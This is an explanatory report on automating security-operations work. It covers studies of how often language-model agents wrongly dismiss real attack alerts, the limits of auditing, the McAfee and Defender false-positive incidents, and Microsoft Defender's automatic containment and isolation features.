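SANS Institute ran the survey for *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024) before most of these agents were on sale. It found that 52% of organizations had automated phishing response, 43% vulnerability management and 42% data enrichment. Respondents were mainly security analysts, managers and architects, and the largest share worked at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The figures cover automation in general, so they could include phishing processes that ended with an analyst's approval.

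Enrichment is the safest of the three, so it is odd that it came last. Some respondents may have counted the lookups in their phishing playbooks as phishing response. Cost and effort probably mattered too. About 68% said the hardest part of SOAR was the engineering work of deploying and maintaining automation, whereas only 29% gave lack of management support as a reason for not automating. In 2024, organizations seem to have chosen what to automate based more on whether it was worth the effort to build than on how safe it was.

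In a more recent survey by Dropzone AI, which sells an AI agent for investigating alerts, 39% of respondents used AI in full production for work such as incident response and threat hunting, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations (Kelly, 2026, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*). The survey's sample size and question wording aren't readily available. An "autonomous investigation" could end with a closed alert or with a recommendation to an analyst, so the share that let AI close alerts unreviewed may be well below 39%. In the 2026 SANS AI Survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, so wide use doesn't mean the tools work well (Help Net Security, *The best defense against AI attacks*).

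### How often language models dismiss real attacks

The most detailed study of these errors is *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, by Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026). They replayed four days of recorded network activity through a working SIEM and selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. For each alert, a language model had to search the SIEM for evidence, then dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst.

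The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, investigated every alert in five common ways. The simplest allowed it up to three searches before it answered. The others had it search step by step, take a majority vote of three investigations, or check its own answer in one of two ways. The simplest method did best overall but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%.

The records of these investigations suggest this happened because the model often treated an empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless, when it showed only that one query had found nothing. When the model searched step by step, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts if every search came back empty, but 30.3% if at least one returned something. With four of the five methods, it had also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although a dismissal, unlike an escalation,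 ends the investigation.

The model made more errors when it checked its own work. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. The other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which the same model plays several roles. A "Strategist" gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. An "Adversary" sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. A "Judge" then decides, and may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search was thorough enough to justify closing it.

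In one case, someone had logged in to a mail account seven times in three minutes from a single internal address. The Strategist called this an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. Since the model was the same, the improvement came from the way the investigation was organized. Much of it seems to come from the Judge, because precision fell from 98% to 85% in a smaller test without it. That test was too small to show whether the Adversary helped. AIDA cost about 11 cents an alert, or roughly $1,100 a day for a SOC with 10,000 alerts.

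Two other studies give error rates for different agents and models. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an incident-response agent on 794 cases, averaging the results over ten runs. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several general-purpose models on two small sets of alerts.

| Test | Real attacks dismissed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simplest method (Tsegai and colleagues) | 91 of 225 (40%) | 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) |
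| AIDA with GPT-4.1 (Tsegai and colleagues) | 7 of 225 (3%) | 12 of 1,022 (1%) |
| Agent in *SIR-Bench* | 14 of 475 (3%) | 85 of 319 (27%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger set (*Before You Hand Over the Wheel*) | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, smaller set | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| GPT-5, smaller set | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 30 |

The tests used different alerts, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. It does show that a low rate of missed attacks can come with many false alarms. The smaller tests are also a weak measure of how often a model misses attacks, because with only five real attacks, a single miss produces a 20% miss rate. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports an even smaller test, with no errors on six alerts.

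AIDA's 3% also needs some caution, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an attacker scanning websites for hidden directories or weaknesses in WordPress, which is noisy and usually happens early in an attack. Of the other five, AIDA dismissed all three alerts about scanning for network services and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to establish a rate, but a SOC would particularly want to catch an intruder with administrator rights.

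AIDA did nearly as well on a second set of recorded activity, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. The one it missed came from a scan that tried many web addresses in turn. The Strategist searched for a single address that appeared only once in the scan, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same incomplete evidence and agreed to dismiss the alert. A separate reviewer is of limited use if it can see only what the investigator looked up.

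GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and current models are much more capable, so the 40% figure probably overstates how often a good agent would fail today. But a team can't assume that any recent or large model will perform well. With AIDA's method, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on a sample of 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attacks and the much larger GPT-OSS 120B caught 61%.

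Organizations that close only high-confidence false positives, as in Google's example, also need the confidence score to stay accurate. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained on real alerts from Windows computers and classified 82.6% correctly. Its developers set a confidence threshold above which "benign" verdicts should be highly reliable, but the threshold shifted from one dataset to the next. They recommend continued monitoring and periodic recalibration.

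### Is closing an alert low-consequence?

Enrichment clearly belongs in the low-consequence class. Closing an alert is a less clear case because, although anyone can reopen it in seconds, somebody first has to notice that the closure was wrong. Organizations usually audit a sample of closed alerts to catch these mistakes, but this works less well than it sounds.

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, 50 of them real and each from a separate attack. The software closes all 9,950 harmless alerts and wrongly closes 2% of the real ones, so it misses one attack a day. If an analyst audits a random 100 of the 9,951 closed alerts each day, there is about a 1% chance that the sample includes the missed attack. Over a year, the software would wrongly close alerts from 365 attacks, and the audits would find about four of them.

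Meanwhile, the audit record would look excellent, with 99.99% of closures correct. Even if the software closed all 50 real alerts, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 60% of the time, so the failure could go unnoticed for a day or two.

Audits work better where real threats are more common. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 5.8% of AI-related alerts in the first half of 2026 were genuine risks. At that rate, 580 of the 10,000 alerts would be real, and the software would wrongly close about 12 of them a day. The audit would have roughly a 12% chance of including at least one of those 12.

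An auditor could focus on the alerts where mistakes are likely. In the tests of the five common methods, every search had returned nothing for about a fifth of the dismissed alerts, and these alerts included 35% of the missed attacks. In the original example, auditing only such alerts would raise the daily chance of finding the missed attack from 1% to only a little under 2%.

Testing the software with attacks the team already knows about would be more effective. If the SOC planted 100 realistic attack alerts and the software wrongly closed 2% of real ones, the team would have an 87% chance of catching at least one mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly uses planted errors to measure whether one model can check another. But planted alerts reveal only the weaknesses the testers thought to include, so some random auditing is still worth doing.

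Reviewing every closure would avoid the sampling problem, but at the $25 a review used earlier, checking 9,951 closed alerts would cost about $249,000 a day. Even if the reviewers never made a mistake, this would be worthwhile only if the average missed attack cost more than $249,000. An intruder on a domain controller might justify that expense, but many real alerts concern something minor, such as a scan that finds nothing, and would not.

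Closing alerts therefore belongs in the low-consequence class only when the attack behind a wrongly closed alert would do little damage, or when another tool would probably detect the attack soon afterwards. One intrusion often sets off several alerts, so a single wrong closure may not matter, but the same software will probably close similar alerts wrongly too. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, all five methods missed the same 26 attack alerts, 20 of which came from WordPress scanning.

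A wrong closure can also affect later alerts. Some SOCs use closed alerts to decide which detection rules to relax, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) warns that this could gradually suppress too many alerts or create blind spots that attackers control. For example, an attacker might trigger the same harmless-looking alert until the software stops raising it. Microsoft's triage agent is partly protected against this because it learns from an analyst's correction only if the analyst explicitly tells it to.

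### The comparison with no review at all

The best reply to these worries is that people never look at many alerts, and even a mediocre agent is better than no review. In Dropzone's survey, 55% of alerts were never investigated, and only 2% of organizations said they fully investigated every one.

Other surveys also found that many alerts go uninvestigated, but they disagree about how many. Prophet Security, another company that sells AI for this work, surveyed 250 security professionals and found that they left 28% of alerts uninvestigated, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). Prophet Security's survey of nearly 300 people a year earlier put the figure at 40%, according to Kohgadai's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (2025). The Ponemon Institute got the highest figure when it surveyed 649 IT and security practitioners for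 Crogl, which sells a security platform. Their organizations could not investigate 63% of daily alerts, according to BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026). All three companies benefit from a large number, but they are probably right that many alerts go uninvestigated. Fuchs (2026) likewise writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper for SANS, that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated in many organizations.

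Analysts also miss attacks in the alerts they do investigate. *SIR-Bench* cites operational data suggesting that experienced analysts typically recognize 85–90% of real attacks under time pressure. The analysts weren't tested on the same cases as the agent, so the comparison is rough.

In the example with 50 real alerts a day, suppose the analysts skip 55% of alerts at random. They never see about 27 of the real ones, and at 85–90% accuracy they recognize 19 or 20 of the rest. If an agent investigates every alert and wrongly closes one real one, it passes the other 49 to the analysts, who should recognize 42 to 44. Nobody notices the agent's mistake, but the SOC still catches more than twice as many attacks.

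That result depends on the analysts having time for every alert the agent escalates. If the agent escalated 27% of harmless alerts, as the one in *SIR-Bench* did, the analysts would receive about 2,650 false alarms a day. At AIDA's rate, they would receive fewer than 120. Both numbers are below the 4,500 alerts they handled before, although escalated alerts may take longer to examine.

The example probably favors the agent too much, because it assumes that analysts skip alerts at random. Most teams start with the alerts that look most serious, so the ones they skip should contain fewer attacks. It is hard to know how many fewer because threats in alerts that nobody investigates never come to light, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, although some become obvious later. In Prophet's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later turned into a serious incident.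 This shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it happens, since a respondent could say yes after one such alert in several years.

Some teams cope with the volume by disabling detection rules. IT-Online reports that 40% of respondents to the same survey had done this, or considered it, because they couldn't investigate the resulting alerts. This is worse than automatic closing because a disabled rule produces no alerts, while an investigator can still find the record of a wrongly closed one later.

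The comparison with no review justifies automatic closing only for alerts that would otherwise go unread. If a SOC already examines every alert about its domain controllers, an agent that closes some of those alerts has to do better than the analysts who read them now. The agent may do better, but the SOC could also let it investigate and have a person decide whether to close each alert. In a study that the Cloud Security Alliance conducted with Dropzone, analysts who had AI help were 22% more accurate than unaided analysts in one scenario and 29% more accurate in another. Having an analyst make the final decision is probably worth the time for the few alerts that could reveal an intruder on a critical system.

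## Quarantining files and blocking traffic

Organizations have let software quarantine files and block connections without review for much longer than they have let it close alerts, even though quarantining and blocking cause more disruption. Users had accepted these automated actions for nearly two decades by 2018, when the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published its low-regret paper. Most of the actions happen inside products that few people think of as automation, such as antivirus programs, mail filters and firewalls.

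### Why nobody approves each case

An antivirus program typically checks a file when a user tries to open it, and the user waits for the result. The program compares the file with definitions of known malware and may also look for suspicious behaviour. If it finds a match, it blocks access and tries to remove the malicious code. If that fails, it quarantines or deletes the file. The vendor writes the definitions, and most computers install new ones automatically.

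A mail filter has a little more time, because few people notice if a message arrives a minute late. It examines the sender, links and attachments, and holds back messages that look like phishing. Some phishing messages get through because the page they link to looked harmless when they arrived. Many mail services therefore keep checking after delivery, and remove a message from every mailbox that received it once they identify the link as malicious. The removal has to be quick because an employee could click the link at any moment.

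Inline network blocking leaves the least time for human review. An inline device, such as a firewall, sits in the path of traffic, so it can drop a malicious connection before it reaches its destination. The device holds up traffic while it decides, so it has to decide within a fraction of a second.

Having an analyst approve each action would defeat the purpose of automating it. If a firewall blocked 10,000 connections a day and an analyst spent one minute on each, reviewing them would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. While a connection awaited review, the firewall would have to either hold it, which would make websites appear broken, or let it through.

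Organizations pre-authorize these actions only in a loose sense. When a company installs antivirus software, it approves a vendor, which then sends it thousands of rules that nobody at the company has read. This approval is less specific than writing a playbook, where a SOC approves a particular rule.

The Johns Hopkins laboratory thought it inconsistent that many organizations let vendors act without review but insisted on approving their own automated responses. It explained this by saying that an organization's weighing of risk and reward partly favours letting the vendor act, but it didn't say why. Perhaps each action affects very little, the vendor tests its rules well, or mistakes are easy to undo. People may also be used to antivirus software, or like having a vendor to blame. Two large failures make it possible to check these explanations.

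### McAfee's faulty update, April 2010

At 6 a.m. Pacific time on April 21, 2010, McAfee released a definition file called DAT 5958, according to a company statement published by Krebs on Security (2010). The file was supposed to detect the virus W32/Wecorl.a, but it also matched svchost.exe, a genuine Windows program that runs many background services. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software blocked or quarantined the program. Some of these computers then restarted repeatedly, while others stayed on but lost their network connection.

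AFP reported in *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010) that McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing environment. Jason (2010), an IT worker whose organization had thousands of affected computers, later attended a question session with a McAfee engineer and gives a fuller account in *Follow-up*. Jason writes that a McAfee employee who had worked there for about 15 years changed the test setup to match a government defence customer's. Nobody restored the standard setup afterwards, so the tests missed the problem on Windows XP.

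McAfee estimated that the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business accounts but wouldn't say how many computers that meant. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses as high as 300,000. That is exactly 0.5% of the 60 million business users McAfee said it protected, so the guess may have come only from multiplying those two figures. The share of accounts affected is a poor guide to the damage, because a single account can cover thousands of computers. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors problems on the internet, reported networks with thousands of machines down and organizations that closed until they could fix them.

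McAfee withdrew the file from its corporate download servers within five hours and released a corrected one later that day. It released a repair tool early the next morning and estimated by that evening that most affected systems were working again.

People had to do much of the repair by hand. Companies distributed updates across their networks with McAfee's ePolicy Orchestrator. The SANS Internet Storm Center noted that this tool seemed to have spread the bad file faster, and that it couldn't undo the damage because the affected machines had lost their network connections. One security executive expected repairs to average 30 minutes per computer, which comes to 150,000 hours if the guess of 300,000 computers is right.

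Attackers also took advantage of the mistake. The security company ESET searched Google for information about the problem and found that three of the first ten results were malicious, as Prince (2010) reports in *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*.

According to Jason, McAfee promised automated controls to prevent the same testing mistake, three separate rounds of testing before each release, and wider use of allow lists to protect critical system files. It also promised a laboratory where customers could have updates tested against their own standard setup, including programs they had written themselves.

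Some customers changed how they installed updates. The University of Houston's *False positive detection of w32/wecorl.a in McAfee 5958 DAT* (2010) advised users to turn off automatic updates temporarily. McAfee suggested that customers either delay each update or test it on a few computers first. Jason describes testing as the option then in use, although it took extra staff time because McAfee released its files at unpredictable hours. Some customers asked for a feature that would automatically release an update to everyone after about four hours on the test machines.

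Both precautions have drawbacks. A computer waiting for an update is exposed to the newest malware. Delay also works only if somebody else installs the update first, and Jason asks what would happen if everybody waited.

All of these changes apply the check to the definition file. Requiring an analyst to approve each quarantine would have been much more work, and it might not have helped with the first few computers. Malware often injects itself into svchost.exe, so an alert about that program would have looked plausible. An analyst would have become suspicious only after seeing the same alert from several machines, and a trial on a few computers reveals that pattern too.

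### Defender's deleted shortcuts, January 2023

Microsoft Defender has optional rules that block behaviour attackers often rely on. One rule stops macros, which are small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. On January 13, 2023, faulty updates made this rule match ordinary Windows shortcuts, and Defender deleted them. The problem started at 8:51 a.m. UTC, according to Microsoft's notice, as repeated by AppRiver. Icons vanished from people's Start menus and taskbars, though the programs were still installed.

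The problem affected only customers that had set the rule to block and had installed one of four faulty updates. Microsoft's account, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), gives no total. But it includes a query for checking whether an organization had the rule set to block on more than 10,000 devices, so Microsoft evidently thought some large customers were at risk.

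A corrected update stopped the deletions but didn't restore the deleted shortcuts. Microsoft published a recovery script that administrators had to run on the affected computers. Ten days after the deletions began, Microsoft was still improving the script, which was by then in its fifth version. The script could recreate Start menu links for many of the affected programs and recover some other shortcuts from backup copies Windows had kept. The changes appeared only after users logged out and back in. According to ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update*, some users had trouble with Microsoft's scripts and wrote their own.

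While the problem lasted, Microsoft advised customers to switch the rule to audit mode, in which Defender records what it would have blocked without blocking it. Customers who did this kept their remaining shortcuts but lost the rule's protection until they turned blocking back on. In the post, Woodgate explained when they could safely do so but announced no change to how Microsoft tests its updates.

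Defender made a similar mistake after an update on April 30, 2026, when it identified genuine DigiCert root certificates as malware. Administrators reported that it had removed some of them. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. The repair was much easier this time. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, told DigiCert's customers that a corrected update should restore the certificates automatically.

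Human approval might not have prevented this one either. Underhill (2026) writes in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that IT teams had to work out whether they faced an intrusion or a faulty detection. In the same month, DigiCert had revoked a few code-signing certificates that it had issued wrongly. It says the two events were unrelated, but an analyst who had heard about the revocations could easily have approved the removal.

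### Why customers accept it

The vendor's testing is the most convincing of the explanations, even though it failed in these cases. McAfee released definition files almost daily, and Jason recalled no comparable failure in about four years, though IEEE Spectrum's writer thought there had been another false-positive problem in 2008. Even two bad files in well over a thousand would be a good record, and few SOCs could test their own playbooks on nearly as many computers as a vendor can. Trusting a vendor's rule while insisting on approving one's own is therefore less inconsistent than it seems. The McAfee episode also suggests that testing matters, because the faulty file got out when the company had stopped testing on a standard version of Windows.

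Narrow scope is a weaker explanation. Quarantining one file on one laptop affects very little, but the vendor sends the same rule to all its customers, so an error in the rule affects a huge number of machines within hours. Customers see an action on one file and tend to overlook the rule's wider reach.

Mistakes are usually easy to undo. If antivirus software quarantines a harmless spreadsheet, an administrator can usually restore it in a few minutes. Even svchost.exe could be restored from quarantine after a small patch was installed, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. But a computer that had lost its network connection couldn't download the patch. In 2023, Defender deleted the shortcuts outright, so customers had to rebuild them. Mistakes are hardest to undo when the software removes something the repair depends on or keeps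 no copy of what it removed.

Habit probably matters less than it seems to. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Prince in 2010 that five years earlier, companies had commonly tested every definition file in full. Jason Miller of Shavlik Technologies told Prince that testing had become difficult because vendors usually released several definition files a day, and every hour of testing left computers exposed to the latest viruses. Pescatore didn't think the McAfee episode justified a return to full testing, though he considered it prudent to wait a few hours or run a simple test. Companies seem to have had a good reason to stop testing every file, even if habit helps explain why few have reconsidered.

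When a false positive causes damage, the vendor pays for very little of it. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) called it unusual for a security company to reimburse customers for a false positive. According to Jason, McAfee's reimbursement was for home and home-office users. Business customers got a free year of an automated security check and four hours of remote consulting. IEEE Spectrum noted that McAfee apparently wouldn't cover consequential damages, such as lost business. McAfee (2010) expected the faulty update to reduce its next quarter's earnings by 1 to 2 cents a share, out of projected adjusted earnings of 58 to 62 cents.

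Customers also had some part in both failures. The McAfee problem apparently affected only those who had turned on a scanning option that was off by default, and the Defender problem affected only those who had set the rule to block. Both groups had chosen stricter protection than the vendor's defaults and got more false positives as a result. An IT manager may still find it easier to explain McAfee's mistake to the board than a mistake in the company's own playbook. That could well influence what managers delegate, but its effect is hard to separate from that of vendors testing their rules more widely.

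### Blocking one address or a whole network

A vendor can recognize a virus without knowing much about the customer, but it usually can't tell which suppliers a company depends on or which internal systems have to communicate. According to the Johns Hopkins paper, vendors rarely take actions by default that depend on such local conditions, which leaves much of the traffic blocking to an organization's own playbooks.

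The potential damage depends heavily on what the rule covers. Firewall rules often describe a range of addresses with a slash and a number. In IPv4, the older and still common addressing system, an address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash is how many of them are fixed. A range written /*n* contains 2^(32 − *n*) addresses, so a /32 is a single address, a /24 contains 256, and a /16 contains 65,536. Typing 16 instead of 24 would block 256 times as many addresses as intended.

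| What the rule blocks | Extent | Who is affected if the block is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One outside address that an attacker has used | 1 address | Anyone who uses a site hosted there, which may be nobody |
| The outside range around it (/24) | 256 addresses | Users of any service in the range, most of them unrelated to the alert |
| A shared service, such as a file-sharing site | One name, often many addresses | Every employee who uses the service |
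| An internal range (/16) | 65,536 addresses | Possibly a whole office or data centre |

When software blocks one known-bad address, the main risk is that the information is out of date. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that sent malware in March could belong to a legitimate business in June. Making blocks expire automatically removes most of this risk.

Blocking is harder when the malware is on a shared service. Attackers use popular file-sharing sites partly because companies are reluctant to block those sites. The software could block only the link to the malicious file and leave everyone else's documents available. But web traffic is normally encrypted, and a firewall that doesn't decrypt it may be able to identify the site but not the requested file. It then has to block the whole site or allow the download. It is often safer to let the antivirus software on the user's computer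 deal with the file.

An internal range is the riskiest of these to block. If a computer in one office starts attacking others, blocking the office's range may stop the attack from reaching the rest of the company. It also disconnects everyone who works there, and perhaps the tools analysts need to remove the block, much as the McAfee update disabled the connections needed to repair it. A playbook should normally be able to block a single outside address without review but need approval to block any internal range. Both actions appear as "block traffic" in a product's feature list, so an organization that automates one can easily automate the other by accident.

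### What trust in AI shows

Arctic Wolf (2026), which sells security monitoring and AI products, published a Sapio Research survey of 1,350 IT and security decision-makers. Only 53% trusted AI to take narrowly defined actions, such as blocking a malicious address at a firewall. Arctic Wolf attributes the reluctance to fear that a false positive would trigger the block.

That figure is surprisingly low for one of the safest kinds of containment. But trust can differ from practice. A manager may trust AI to block addresses and still require approval because an auditor expects it, or distrust it and let it act anyway because nobody is on duty at night. The respondents were directors or more senior, according to Southeast Asia Connect, so some may not know exactly what their playbooks do.

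According to Cybersecurity Dive, more than half of the companies said they let AI agents block malicious addresses and domains, and no other task reached half. This wording describes permission, which is closer to practice than trust is, but a company could say it allows blocking even if an analyst has to approve each block or it hasn't installed the tool. Only 34% of the companies described their use of AI in security as mature, and nearly half said they were at an early stage, so some of the 53% were probably describing what they would accept in future.

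The answers don't closely match the risk of the action either. Southeast Asia Connect reports that 56% of the Singapore respondents trusted AI to patch vulnerabilities without human oversight. That is slightly more than the worldwide figure for blocking an address, although a bad patch can break an important system and the 2018 grid lists patching among the actions that need oversight. Singapore's respondents may be more enthusiastic about AI than the rest. Still, some people seem to have given their opinion of AI in general rather than of the particular action.

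Another survey, Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), found that only 14% of security professionals let AI take remediation actions with no human in the loop. Remediation covers much more than blocking an address, so the two results are compatible.

Neither percentage measures how many organizations let software block traffic without review. Nearly every company with a firewall and a mail filter does that, including most of the 47% who didn't say they trusted AI with it. Firewall logs would be better evidence than a question about trust, because they could show how many addresses the software blocked in a given month without review and how many of those blocks someone later had to remove.

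## Isolating computers

Isolating a computer nearly always stops somebody from working, unlike blocking an outside address that nobody uses. For years, Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint isolated a computer only when an analyst or a playbook written by the customer triggered it. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* traces manual isolation back to the 2017 Creators Update of Windows 10. Defender can now isolate some computers by itself, through a feature called automatic attack disruption. Microsoft turns the feature on by default, so customers who don't change the setting delegate containment to it.

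### How separate alerts become one action

Microsoft divides the process into three stages. Defender first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. It then identifies the computers and accounts the attacker is using, and finally contains them.

The first stage makes the others possible. In the earlier example, the foreign login and the unfamiliar program could each have been harmless. But if the employee also opened a phishing email that afternoon, and the program is now trying to log in to other computers, the four events together are hard to explain innocently. A playbook that handles each alert separately could easily miss the connection.

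The verdict draws on several kinds of machine-learning model, and Microsoft says it keeps confidence at 99% or higher for containment. It runs each new detector in audit mode first, then releases it to customers gradually. This precaution is valuable because a faulty McAfee file disabled many computers within hours in 2010.

Customers don't write these detection rules. The vendor decides what counts as an attack, so in that respect attack disruption is closer to antivirus software than to a SOAR playbook. A single mistake does more harm than an antivirus error, though, because it can disconnect a user from the network, where antivirus software might remove one spreadsheet.

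An organization can have attack disruption switched on and still get little protection from it. Microsoft says that a customer needs the relevant Defender product both to detect an attack and to respond to it. jeffreyappel.nl, a practitioner's blog about Microsoft security products, reports that some organizations haven't configured all the components correctly.

### Containing a computer and isolating it

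Microsoft uses "contain" and "isolate" for two different actions. If Defender contains a laptop, the other computers block traffic to and from it. If Defender isolates the laptop, the laptop blocks its own traffic.

| | Contain device | Isolate device |
|---|---|---|
| Where the block operates | On other Windows computers that run Defender | On the suspect computer |
| Does the suspect computer need Defender? | No | Yes |
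| What the attacker can still reach from it | The internet and any machine without Defender | Very little, apart from connections the customer has exempted |
| Practical weakness | The block can take up to five minutes to reach the other computers | The block can't take effect while the suspect computer is offline |
| When automatic use began | 2023 | May 2026, in preview |

The difference between containment and isolation matters most away from the office. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) gives the example of a compromised laptop in a coffee shop. Containment does almost nothing there because no other company computers are nearby to block the laptop, and the attacker can keep copying files over the internet. Isolation works on any network. However, many factory machines can't run Defender, so they can be contained but not isolated.

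If a computer is offline when Defender tries to isolate it, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, according to Microsoft. After that, an administrator has to issue the order again. An employee who shuts a compromised laptop on Friday evening and opens it on Tuesday morning could therefore reconnect it to the company network without it being isolated. Containment avoids this problem because the other computers are already blocking the laptop when it returns.

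Defender can also contain a user, which makes computers running Defender block network logins from that person's account and end its remote sessions. The account itself stays enabled. A test described on jeffreyappel.nl simulated an attack that started on a server without Defender. The attacker stole a domain administrator's password there, created a spare administrator account and connected to a domain controller. Defender ended the session and contained both accounts, but the attacker still controlled the original server. The test shows that containment can work even after an intruder has obtained the highest privileges on the network, though one laboratory attack can't show how reliable the feature is.

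### From a limited trial to automatic isolation

Microsoft began testing user containment with selected customers in November 2022 and offered it widely in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender can automatically contain compromised user accounts*. Microsoft called it an "on-by-default capability". In 2023, the company also extended attack disruption to customers whose only Microsoft security product was Defender for Endpoint.

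User containment has always been automatic. Only the software can contain a user, though analysts with the right permissions can release one. Isolation followed the more usual order and was manual for nine years before Microsoft's release notes listed the automatic version as a preview in May 2026.

Microsoft gives a reasonable explanation for adding isolation. In many attacks, the intruder relies on a stolen password, so containing the account is enough. But Microsoft says it increasingly sees serious attacks that begin on the computer itself. Malicious code already running there can steal another password or wait for instructions, even after Defender has contained the first account.

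It isn't entirely clear whether automatic isolation is also on by default. trackr.live says it is on for customers who meet the requirements, but bases this on how Microsoft usually introduces such features. The release note doesn't mention a default.

In November 2026, Microsoft extended attack disruption to computers that the attacker hasn't reached yet. Microsoft's *defender news* describes a preview feature called vulnerability shielding, which temporarily restricts access to computers with an unpatched security flaw. Before an attack, an AI agent can propose a restriction and simulate its effect against 90 days of past activity, but a person must approve the restriction. During an attack, Defender by default applies restrictions without approval.

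### Which computers are in scope

Automatic isolation covers only workstations that the organization manages through Defender, but Defender can still contain servers automatically, according to trackr.live. If all the company's Windows computers block a file server, employees will notice little difference between containment and isolation, because the server's purpose is to exchange data with other computers in the company.

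As with domain controllers, Defender only partially contains DNS servers, which translate names into addresses, and DHCP servers, which assign addresses to computers. To do this, it has to identify the server's role correctly, and trackr.live advises customers to check which machines Defender has tagged as critical.

Microsoft argues that critical servers produce less unusual but harmless activity than other machines, so a detection there is more likely to be real. That is plausible, since nobody should be opening email attachments on a domain controller. But wrongly isolating a critical server does far more damage, so a higher chance of being right doesn't by itself justify full isolation. Partial containment is better because it limits the damage from a false alarm.

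Whether a computer is a workstation or a server is only a rough guide to the consequences of isolating it. trackr.live mentions trading-floor computers and operating-room tablets as machines that an organization may be unable to lose even briefly. Both could count as workstations. Defender has no information about how much harm an hour without one of them would do unless somebody at the organization provides it.

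### What customers can exempt

Customers can exclude user accounts, groups of devices and internet addresses from automatic containment, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. Microsoft advises against it because an attacker can keep operating on anything that is excluded. To opt out of attack disruption entirely, a customer has to open a support case and explain why. Microsoft then still sends alerts but takes no automatic action.

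The settings for groups of devices are easy to misread, because Defender can disconnect a computer without approval even when the customer requires approval before it removes a malicious file from any folder. Microsoft's configuration guide states that attack disruption can act without manual approval at any of the "semi" levels, which include that setting. To exempt a group, the customer must select "no automated response", which also turns off automated investigations on those devices. A hospital that exempted its operating-room tablets to keep them connected would therefore lose automatic malware cleanup on them as well.

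A second type of exclusion lets the computer be isolated but keeps some of its connections open. Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* gives management tools and other security software as examples. Microsoft made these exclusions generally available in October 2025, before automatic isolation existed. trackr.live, quoting Microsoft's updated documentation, reports that automatic isolation follows the same exclusion rules. An exclusion that an analyst wrote for occasional manual isolation could therefore apply to every automatic isolation too. If the exclusion is too broad, the attacker may be able to use a connection it leaves open.

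Microsoft has also added Selective Response Actions, which let organizations decide which disruptive actions Defender may take on their most sensitive systems. Organizations make this choice when they first connect a machine to Defender. The feature entered preview in May 2026 and became generally available in June.

### How long isolation lasts and who can end it

Microsoft describes automatic isolation as time-limited but does not give the limit. iTnews confirms that it ends after a set period unless someone ends it sooner. But when a customer's own playbook orders isolation through Defender, it lasts until somebody releases the computer, according to Attic Security, whose product orders isolation this way.

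Ending isolation automatically limits the harm from a false alarm. If Defender isolates a salesperson's laptop by mistake while the IT team is away, the laptop will eventually reconnect without help. The timer would also reconnect an infected laptop that nobody had dealt with yet. Without knowing the time limit, customers can't judge how serious either problem would be over a weekend.

Microsoft's current documentation says user containment ends within five days, whereas an older walkthrough on jeffreyappel.nl gives a limit of 12 hours. The longer period gives analysts more time to investigate but makes an unnoticed mistake more harmful.

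Security operators can release an isolated computer at any time, but only a Global Administrator can release a contained user. That role is one of the most powerful in a Microsoft system, and Microsoft advises customers to reserve it for emergencies. Microsoft says a customer's security team can undo all automatic actions, which may be true of the team as a whole, but the analyst on duty overnight is unlikely to be a Global Administrator.

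Some companies route all traffic from remote workers' laptops through a VPN, an encrypted connection to the office. Microsoft warns that these laptops can't reach Defender's cloud service once they are isolated. Analysts would then be unable to monitor them, and presumably couldn't release them remotely either. Microsoft recommends letting Defender's traffic bypass the VPN.

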